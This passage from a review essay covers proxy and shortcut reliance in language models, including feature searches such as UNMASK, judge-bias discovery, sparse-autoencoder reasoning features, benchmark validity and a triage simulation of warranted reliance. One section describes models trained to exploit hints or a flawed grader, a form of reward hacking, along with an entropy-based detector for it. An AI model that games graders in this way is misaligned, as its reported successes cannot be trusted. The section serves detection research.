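Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. It was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on SpaceNLI, which asks whether one statement about locations follows from another. With three options, a kappa above 0.6 means at least 73% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

To test whether language models use the same words, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on test questions the classifier got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the first group, with p-values of 0.007 to 0.033. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.) But after adjusting for the 11 families of models tested, the researchers found that these four p-values rose to between 0.06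 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

Even a clear difference would have other possible explanations. The predictable questions may be easier. If "yes" is the more common answer, the classifier would lean toward it, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would also do better on the predictable questions. Rewriting questions so that the telltale words point to a wrong answer would be a better test.

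Word counts also miss cues that depend on comparing two parts of the input, such as how many words a premise and a hypothesis share. Training a language model on the test questions could show that some of these cues exist, but not what they are.

### Proposing features and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to propose features in words and code, then test each one. Their main example is MNLI, a collection of premise–hypothesis pairs like SNLI. The procedure has five steps:

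1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples, 40 at a time and without their labels. For each batch it suggests up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Programs and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, remove duplicates and get faulty code rewritten or discarded, which left 172 features.
3. A statistical test checks whether each feature is associated with a label. Features that pass must pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples. The procedure ranks the survivors by strength, precision and how common they are, and keeps ten.
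4. The trained classifier labels examples in which the feature is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier relies on the feature, it should choose that label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the right answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer without seeing the original label. The feature passes if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

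The third step measures association with an odds ratio. For example, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds are 53 to 47 and 28 to 72, so the ratio is about 2.9.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the last two steps to classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose biases on this task other researchers had already documented. Here are five of the ten features:

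| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability after removal (points) | Verified in BERT | Verified in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
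| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

Nine features passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three of the nine are versions of word overlap and most of the others involve negation or absolute words, so there are fewer than nine separate proxies.

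A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the feature, as Ravuru and Srivastava argue from the last row, but that row is a poor example. Removing the feature lowered BERT's probability by more than removing some of the features that passed. The test had only 27 edited examples, and the researchers calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. There is better evidence for their finding that RoBERTa appears not to use three features that BERT uses, since those effects stayed below 3 points in all three training runs.

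Like other rewrites, these edits can have side effects. A reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts kept the right answer. GPT-4o also removed several features at once when an example had more than one, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each feature contributes. Retraining provides separate evidence that the features matter. Ravuru and Srivastava used the features to retrain BERT, and their best method raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which word overlap often points to the wrong answer.

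### Length and format in preference data

The first three steps need only a dataset, so Ravuru and Srivastava also ran them on RewardBench 2, where each item has chosen and rejected answers. In one section, answers were more likely to be rejected if they had more than 300 words (odds ratio 6.4) or more than three bullet points (6.1). In the factual section, answers with headings were more likely to be chosen (2.8). In mathematics, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were also more likely to be chosen (22.7).

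They describe these results as a rediscovery of known biases in reward models. But they didn't test a reward model, and the direction of the correlation matters. If long answers are usually the rejected ones, a reward model that favours length will score worse on this section. The search shows that the benchmark contains length and format cues that could help or mislead a reward model.

The search also doesn't distinguish proxies from the target property, so someone still has to read the list to separate them. In the safety section, apologies predicted the chosen answer (25.5), probably because the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal. In a section where questions have several acceptable answers, the names of the Hogwarts houses also predicted the chosen answer (3.6), presumably because one question asked for them.

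A search can also miss cues that exist, which is harder to notice. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. This could mean that the section has no surface cues, or that its cues are hard to write as a line of code. Tone, topic and reasoning style are mostly hard to write that way.

### How a long search produces false alarms

UNMASK tested 172 features against three labels, or 516 pairs. If no feature had any real association with a label, a threshold of 0.05 would still let through up to about 26 of them by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava guard against this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pacchiardi and colleagues also used for their 11 families. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

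0.05 × i / number of tests

It then accepts every result up to the last p-value that falls below its limit. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should be false. For UNMASK, the resulting threshold was about 0.004 instead of 0.05. The second test, on held-out examples, removes more of the results that passed by chance.

Film reviews provided a check on the editing step. Ten features from each of two collections passed the statistical tests, nearly all of them words of praise or criticism such as "excellent". Thirteen of the 20 were common enough to test by editing, and none had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. The editing step therefore filters out some features that pass the statistical tests. BERT may still use these words, because the edit has to keep a positive review positive, which leaves other praise for BERT to use.

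*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a similar search for judges, has much weaker protection. It starts from a judge's mistakes rather than from patterns in the data. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show one of seven known biases, and the judge picks an answer and explains its choice. The teacher reads the explanations of the wrong choices and names possible new biases, such as a preference for novel information. To test a new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, a set of about 620 pairs with objectively right answers, to show that bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list and the cycle repeats, up to four times.

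Across seven open models, the search accepted between 14 and 48 biases per judge, and the rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. But the search accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, even by one mistake. A rewrite with no systematic effect would raise the error rate almost half the time, so if 40 of the proposed biases were imaginary, the search might accept nearly 20 of them.

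The rule accepts biases especially easily when the judge is weak. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the most accepted biases (48), but its error rate was already 48.6% before any rewriting. A judge that guessed on the rewritten pairs would exceed that error rate about three times in four. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models have fewer biases, which may well be true, but the acceptance rule alone would produce some of this pattern.

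The average rise is too large to be mostly chance, but the named biases may not have caused it. In a check on another benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to the length of the originals, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Because some of the rise remained, they conclude that length isn't the main cause. Yet most of the rise disappeared, so either the judge was responding largely to length or the cuts removed the passages that carried the bias. Testing rewrites of the same length with no bias added would help distinguish these explanations.

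Biases found in the smallest judge also misled larger ones. Lai and colleagues used ten of these biases to build a harder benchmark, on which GPT-4o picked the worse answer 74.7% of the time. But they kept only rewrites that misled Qwen3-32B with the answers in both orders, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such biases matter in ordinary use.

### Internal features that respond to cue words

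UNMASK can only find patterns that someone can write as code, but a model's activations may contain features that are hard to describe in advance. Researchers often look for these with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Sun and colleagues used to find formatting features. To find features for reasoning, they compare text that contains step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and pick the features that differ most between the two. This comparison, like a probe's labels, can't separate reasoning from whatever usually accompanies it, such as the word "wait".

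*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) tested features chosen in this way. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text. They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text, because a few stray words shouldn't activate a feature that represents reasoning.

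Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. For large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main experiments was 23% to 66%. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response, so some of the weak effects are probably false alarms.

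The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, the model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed this test, and many turned out to respond to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

In the second test, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could learn from failed attempts, so even a fairly good feature might fail. Running the same search on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often good features fail, and so how much weight to give a failure. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, in which case testing them one at a time would miss it.

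Their explanation for why these features favour cue words starts with a simple model of the activations:

activations = a × cue + b × reasoning

The cue always lies along the same direction. The reasoning part varies from one text to the next and spreads over n directions, so its typical size along each is b/√n. The autoencoder is meant to represent the activations with only a few active features, so its training minimises

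squared reconstruction error + λ × total size of the active features

If its features line up exactly with these directions, the best solution shrinks the size along each direction by λ/2 and sets any size below λ/2 to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the reasoning part covers four directions, its typical size along each is 0.5, and about half of its strength (measured by the sum of squares) remains. If it covers 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and only about 1% remains.

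Ma and colleagues prove that what remains of the reasoning part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The cue and the reasoning are equally strong in this example, so the autoencoder keeps the cue only because it is concentrated in one place. A real autoencoder learns its own directions and might find a more compact description of reasoning. The theorem therefore shows how the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

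### Committing to an answer too early

With a model that reasons in writing, an evaluator can also look at when it settles on an answer. If it has settled before the reasoning gets anywhere, the answer may have come from a shortcut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turned this idea into a detector in September 2026. They cut off the model's reasoning after each step, add a marker that forces it to answer, and measure the entropy of its probabilities for the next token:

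entropy = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The detector combines the entropy at every step into a score that is high when entropy is low from early on. It doesn't require the right answer or a hypothesis about the shortcut.

To test it, Zhang and colleagues gave three small models known shortcuts. In one setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value. In another, the prompt contained the answer without explaining what it was; in mathematics problems, it appeared as the question's number. Training rewarded the model for right answers, regardless of how it reached them. In the third, the program that graded answers during training had a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of 5.

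They define shortcut reasoning by removing the hint. A response counts as a shortcut if the model gets the answer right with the hint but wrong without it. For the flawed grader, it counts if the answer passes the flawed version but fails a correct one. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models:

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
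| Answer placed in the prompt | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning and looked for signs of a shortcut, did worse than the new detector in every setting on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The comparison favours the new detector somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its threshold on labelled examples, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut won't have.

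The definition also mislabels some responses. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and ignores the hint. It will still be right with the hint and wrong without it in 21% of paired attempts (0.3 × 0.7), and each of those counts as a shortcut. Conversely, if a model copies the hint on a problem it could have solved, the response counts as faithful. Repeated attempts with and without the hint would reduce the first error but not the second.

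Early commitment is itself a proxy for using a shortcut. A model asked for 7 + 5 should be confident in the answer before it writes any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult questions for mathematics, so false alarms could be more common in ordinary use. The detector could also miss a model that relies on a misleading cue in the middle of a long calculation, because its confidence might rise as gradually as in sound reasoning.

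### Comparing whole benchmarks

A proxy can also affect a whole benchmark, and comparing that benchmark with others may reveal this even if nobody has identified the cue. Psychologists say a test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different properties. If a reasoning benchmark ranks models in the same order as a vocabulary test but in a different order from other reasoning benchmarks, it probably measures something other than reasoning.

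Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published up to 2024 and found that only 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with others for similar properties. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave readers no way to judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. The 29 reviewers often had to interpret unclear articles, and when two of them coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

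In September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, which was either one of four capabilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, or one of seven aspects of safety. They then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. This could mean some of them measure the wrong thing, or that their designers mean different things by a word such as "bias". Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept. Sometimes benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept, which suggests a score partly reflects how well a model handles the format.

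Rankings combine thousands of answers, so the researchers also compared pairs of benchmarks question by question. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

One version gives each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict held-out answers better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. The formula assumes that one ability is enough to describe performance on a benchmark, but the researchers warn that this won't be true for every benchmark.

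A more direct test found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning more closely than bias. The test takes a benchmark's average correlation with a suspected alternative concept and subtracts its average correlation with the other benchmarks for its stated concept. The researchers ran it only on benchmarks they already suspected. Testing all 56 benchmarks against each of the ten other concepts would have required 560 tests and created many more chances of a false alarm, but testing only the suspected ones could miss other mislabelled benchmarks.

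Capability benchmarks may agree closely simply because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this undermines earlier attempts to extract abilities from benchmark scores. Those attempts used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain many correlated scores. A factor in human test results may represent an ability, but the dominant factor for language models turned out mostly to track size.

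A larger model may really be better at reasoning, so subtracting the effect of size could remove real differences in ability. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. On a public leaderboard of language models, this removed the dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than an existing method that adapts scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. The approach is harder to apply to the leading commercial models, because developers rarely publish the sizes of those models.

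## How much reliance the evidence warrants

A model may be right to rely on a proxy, because the proxy carries information about the target property. People's simple heuristics often work for the same reason. Warranted reliance is the weight that the available evidence justifies putting on a proxy, which determines how far the output should move when the proxy changes.

To determine how much small networks should rely on a proxy given the evidence, Hermann and colleagues compared them with an optimal classifier. In August 2026, Wu and Xiao made a similar comparison for language models in a paper first titled *Proxy Reliance in Large Language Model Decisions Is Uncalibrated to Predictive Evidence*.

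### A triage task with a known answer

The models acted as triage specialists and chose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Each patient had 6, 12 or 18 numerical fields. Two-thirds were task fields, which determined the patient's true risk. The rest were proxy fields, which correlated with membership of a group that no prompt mentioned. Wu and Xiao wrote the rule for risk, so they could decide whether the proxy fields added any information about risk beyond the task fields.

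For each of 99 pairs, they set one patient's proxy fields to the values for group 1, then to those for group 0, and each model judged both versions against the same second patient, in both orders. The measure of reliance is

proxy effect = P(model picks the patient, group 1 values) − P(model picks the patient, group 0 values)

The reference is the proxy effect of a perfect decision-maker, one who ranks patients by true risk, measured with the same procedure. A model shows over-reliance if its effect is clearly above the reference and under-reliance if it is clearly below. If the difference could be due to chance, the verdict is "warranted reliance". A later version of the paper calls this verdict "no resolved difference", which is more accurate because a small sample can fail to reveal a real error.

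Here are the results, in percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six fields and no example patients. The proxy fields had either medical names, such as "inflammation composite", or social ones, such as "residential risk factor".

| Do the proxies predict risk? | Names | Proxy effect | Reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Medical | 11.1 | 0 | Over-reliance |
| Yes | Medical | 12.6 | 14.1 | Warranted |
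| No | Social | 2.5 | 0 | Warranted |
| Yes | Social | 4.5 | 14.1 | Under-reliance |

The first two rows show almost the same behaviour but have opposite verdicts. An audit that checked only whether the decision changed would treat them alike.

But Sonnet could not know which row it was in. The prompt contained no past cases and included a statement that higher values indicate greater severity. A careful reader who believed that statement would give the "inflammation composite" some weight. The verdict of over-reliance in the first row therefore describes how well Sonnet's decisions fit the simulated world, and is poor evidence that Sonnet reasoned badly.

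### Reliance that stays put

The fairer test gave the models 80 example patients with their risk scores. The reference was now a learner, a Bayesian linear regression fitted on those same 80 patients, so that ordinary uncertainty from a small sample wouldn't count against the models. Wu and Xiao varied how much the proxies contributed to risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation. These are the proxy effects with 12 fields and medical names, in percentage points:

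| Contribution of the proxies | Reference learner | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| Low | 4.0 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Medium | 13.1 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| High | 23.2 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 31.8 |

DeepSeek's effect was 24 points when the reference was zero and 21 when the reference was 23. Anyone who tested only the second case (the bottom row) would conclude that DeepSeek weighed the proxies about right, but its effect was nearly the same when the reference was zero.

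To summarise each model's response, Wu and Xiao fitted a line:

model's effect = α + γ × learner's effect

γ would be 1 for a model that adjusted fully to the evidence and 0 for one that ignored it. Across the four models and both sets of names, γ ranged from −0.08 to 0.15. Every confidence interval included 0 and excluded 1, but some reached nearly 0.5, so weak adjustment remains possible. When Wu and Xiao measured GPT-5.6 Terra twice more in October and averaged the runs, γ was 0.28, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53, so that model probably does adjust a little.

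DeepSeek's results call for more caution than the other models'. It often changed its answer when the two patients swapped places. On the pairs where its answers didn't depend on the order, the proxies' effect fell from 24.2 to 2.7. The other models' effects shrank less. Wu and Xiao point out that this restriction may remove the very decisions that the proxies influence, but DeepSeek's large drop does suggest that the proxies mostly tipped choices that were already unstable.

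These problems were hard to detect from accuracy. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15.2 points between the weakest and strongest evidence, but most of that gain came from the right answers moving toward choices Qwen was already making, rather than from learning. When Wu and Xiao scored Qwen's choices at the weakest level against the true ranking at the strongest, accuracy still rose by 12.1 points.

### What the models may be responding to

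A control experiment suggests that the models produced these results by assuming that a higher value means a sicker patient, not by detecting the hidden group. Wu and Xiao used proxies with no predictive value and replaced their numbers with four ordered levels, or with arbitrary two-letter codes for the same four levels. Sonnet's effect fell from 21.2 points with numbers to 8.6 with ordered levels and −1.5 with codes. Qwen's was 26.8 with ordered levels and 10.1 with codes. The assumption no longer works with the codes because they have no visible order.

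The models were also poor at learning the rule in general. With 12 fields and uninformative proxies, Sonnet ranked 29.8% of pairs wrongly, while the regression got 2% wrong. The models' failure to adjust to the proxies may therefore be part of a wider difficulty in working out a formula from 80 rows of numbers.

Social names reduced reliance, but not in response to evidence. With 12 fields, no examples and uninformative proxies, they lowered the effect by 20.7 points for Sonnet and 6.6 for DeepSeek. This brought Sonnet close to the correct effect of zero, but social names also led to under-reliance when the proxies were informative. When Sonnet saw 80 examples, its effect under social names rose to 15.7 points even though the proxies in those examples had no correlation with risk, while the learner's effect was −1.0.

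### Three grounds for objecting

Wu and Xiao's reference learner settles one kind of objection to a proxy, that in the case at hand it predicts nothing beyond what the other evidence already provides. In one set of examples, they raised the correlation between the proxies and the risk scores from 0 to 0.4, but the proxies still added very little once the task fields were known. The learner's effect rose by only 2 points, to 1.0, while Sonnet's rose by 12, to 34.3, so Sonnet may have counted the same evidence twice.

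A second objection is that the correlation won't last. The usual advice is to prefer features that cause the outcome, because their relationship to it should hold in new places. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to likely causes, on both familiar and unfamiliar populations. For example, high blood pressure is more plausibly an effect of diabetes than a cause, but it still helps predict who has diabetes.

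Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled as causes had changed their relationship with the outcome from one population to another, while many of the others had hardly changed. The proxies did well because they happened to be stable. To show what happens otherwise, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

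y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is a cause and r is a list of non-causal features. During training, s was 1. When it stayed at 1, the model with all the features did better, and when it flipped to −1, the model with x alone did better.

The same equation shows how much decay a proxy can survive. Let B be the variation in y that the non-causal features account for in training. If they are independent of x and there is plenty of training data, the average squared error beyond the noise is

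all features: (1 − s)² × B

x alone: s² × B

Using the proxies therefore helps as long as their link with the outcome keeps more than half its original strength. If the link reverses completely, the first model's penalty is 4B and the second's is B. So if the link will either hold or reverse, the proxies are worth using on average when the chance of a reversal is below one in four. Someone who can't tolerate the larger penalty from a reversal might still reject them.

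This calculation requires some idea of where the model will be used. Bell and Wang found that 44% of the 287 papers they surveyed objected to correlations because they fail to generalise, but that researchers rarely specified which conditions a correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds everywhere, so without specified conditions the objection would apply to every feature.

A proxy can also be impermissible or off-task even when it predicts well. Wu and Xiao describe the usual legal distinction. Using a variable because it predicts an outcome is ordinarily legitimate, but using it as a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race is proxy discrimination. A single field can both predict the outcome and stand in for the protected attribute, and Wu and Xiao say their reference can't show whether a use is lawful or fair.

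### Drug use that the record doesn't mention

The off-task version of this objection is clearest when a model has to report what a document contains. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave language models the social history sections of hospital notes and asked whether each patient's drug use was current, past, or none or unknown. They then counted false positives, meaning notes with no recorded drug use for which the model reported some. These are the rates for Llama-3.1-70B:

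| Prompt | Notes that record alcohol use | Other notes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| With three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| With a warning not to infer | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Smoking had a similar effect. When the model had only instructions, it produced false positives in 61.1% of smokers' notes and 29.8% of other notes. Drinkers and smokers may well be more likely to use drugs, but that wouldn't excuse the error, because a doctor who reads "current drug use" in an extracted record will assume that somebody wrote it down.

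The warning instructed the model to extract only explicitly stated information and never to assume that one behaviour implies another. It reduced false positives in both kinds of note, but the gap between them stayed almost the same. The warning seems to have made the model less likely to report drug use in any note, without making it much less sensitive to whatever distinguishes the drinkers' notes.

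Mentions of alcohol explain only part of that difference. When Sakib and colleagues deleted them, the false-positive rate in drinkers' notes fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. This supports their conclusion that the mentions cause some false reports, but most of the gap remained, so other content in those notes must matter too. Among notes that recorded alcohol use, men's also had a higher false-positive rate than women's (71.2% against 53.7%). That difference could come from what doctors write about men, since nobody changed the patient's sex while keeping the rest of the note the same.

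The false positive rate also combines two different errors. Some notes say that the patient denies using drugs, so a report of drug use contradicts them. Others don't mention drugs, and for those a report of drug use might be a reasonable guess in answer to a different question.

### The same change under different questions

Suppose that, among patients whose notes don't mention drugs, 12% of drinkers and 4% of non-drinkers use them. A model's stated probability of drug use rises by 8 points when "drinks alcohol" replaces "doesn't drink". Whether this is a mistake depends on what the model is for:

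| Use of the output | Warranted change | An 8-point rise is |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the note states | 0 | An error: off-task |
| Estimate drug use in the same hospital | 8 points | Sound |
| Estimate it where drinkers and non-drinkers use drugs equally | 0 | An error: the correlation has gone |
| Estimate it for a decision that may not take alcohol into account | 0 | An error: impermissible |

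The metal token in the chest X-rays is a similarly mixed case. It helped predict pneumonia within the original hospitals, so the first objection fails there. The second applies once the network is used at another hospital or the technicians change their habits. A doctor who wants to know what the image shows about this patient's lungs could raise the third objection even at the original hospitals.

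Before testing, evaluators therefore need to state what question the output should answer, the population and period in which it will be used, and which inputs should be allowed to influence it. They also need to state what other evidence the model will have, because a proxy that is useful alone may add nothing to a full record. If they decide these things after testing, they can nearly always find a reason to judge a given change in the output either wrong or acceptable.

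The test should then closely match the intended use. In a separate check with Sonnet, Wu and Xiao found that leaving the proxy fields out of the test understated the effect by 13.9 points, and giving them social instead of medical names understated it by 8.3. Testing on a different mix of patients mattered less, at 2.6 points. Case difficulty also matters. When the prompt gave the exact scoring formula, the proxy effect was zero, so finding no effect on an easy task is weak evidence about decisions that the main evidence does not settle.

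### When nobody knows the right answer

Wu and Xiao could calculate how much reliance was warranted because they had written the rule that generated the risk. With real patients, an evaluator would have to fit the reference learner to recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are themselves a proxy, as health costs were for medical need, the learner will reproduce the proxy's faults and the evaluator will count harmful reliance as warranted.

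The reference also depends on the choice of learner. In the simulation, risk was a weighted sum of the fields, so a linear regression had the right form. On real data, a more flexible learner might extract more predictive information from the same proxy and give a higher reference. Evaluators could fit several plausible learners, report the range of references, and withhold a verdict when the model's effect falls within it.

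A regression also uses only the examples it is given. A language model's training data may include information that people in some neighbourhoods struggle to get care, so the model could be right to give a neighbourhood field some weight even if 80 patients show no clear pattern. Such information couldn't help in the simulation, because the field names had no connection with how the fields worked. In a real clinic, a difference between the model's weighting and the regression's could be an error by the model or could reflect relevant information missing from the examples.

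Wu and Xiao used hospital records of patients with diabetes but assigned the risk scores by their own rule, so their data were only partly real. When they replaced each patient's insurer and admission source with the values expected for another group, Sonnet's choices moved by only 0.2 points. This offers little reassurance, because in 1,158 of 1,200 cases the replacement didn't change whether the patient was on Medicaid or paying their own bills. When Wu and Xiao changed the insurer directly from private to Medicaid, under a rule in which this raised the risk, the effect on Sonnet's choices was 40.3 points, compared with a reference of 10.4.

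When a model judges written answers, there may be no outcome data for estimating how much weight a cue deserves. The warranted weight on length, for example, depends on how much better longer answers are, given everything else the judge can see, and calculating that requires the measure of quality that the judge was supposed to provide. An evaluator can still define the warranted weight of some cues as zero. If the judge is told to grade only the text, for instance, changing a label beside it should not change the grade. For a cue that is permitted and partly informative, the evaluator can measure how strongly the judge responds but can't tell whether the response is too strong.
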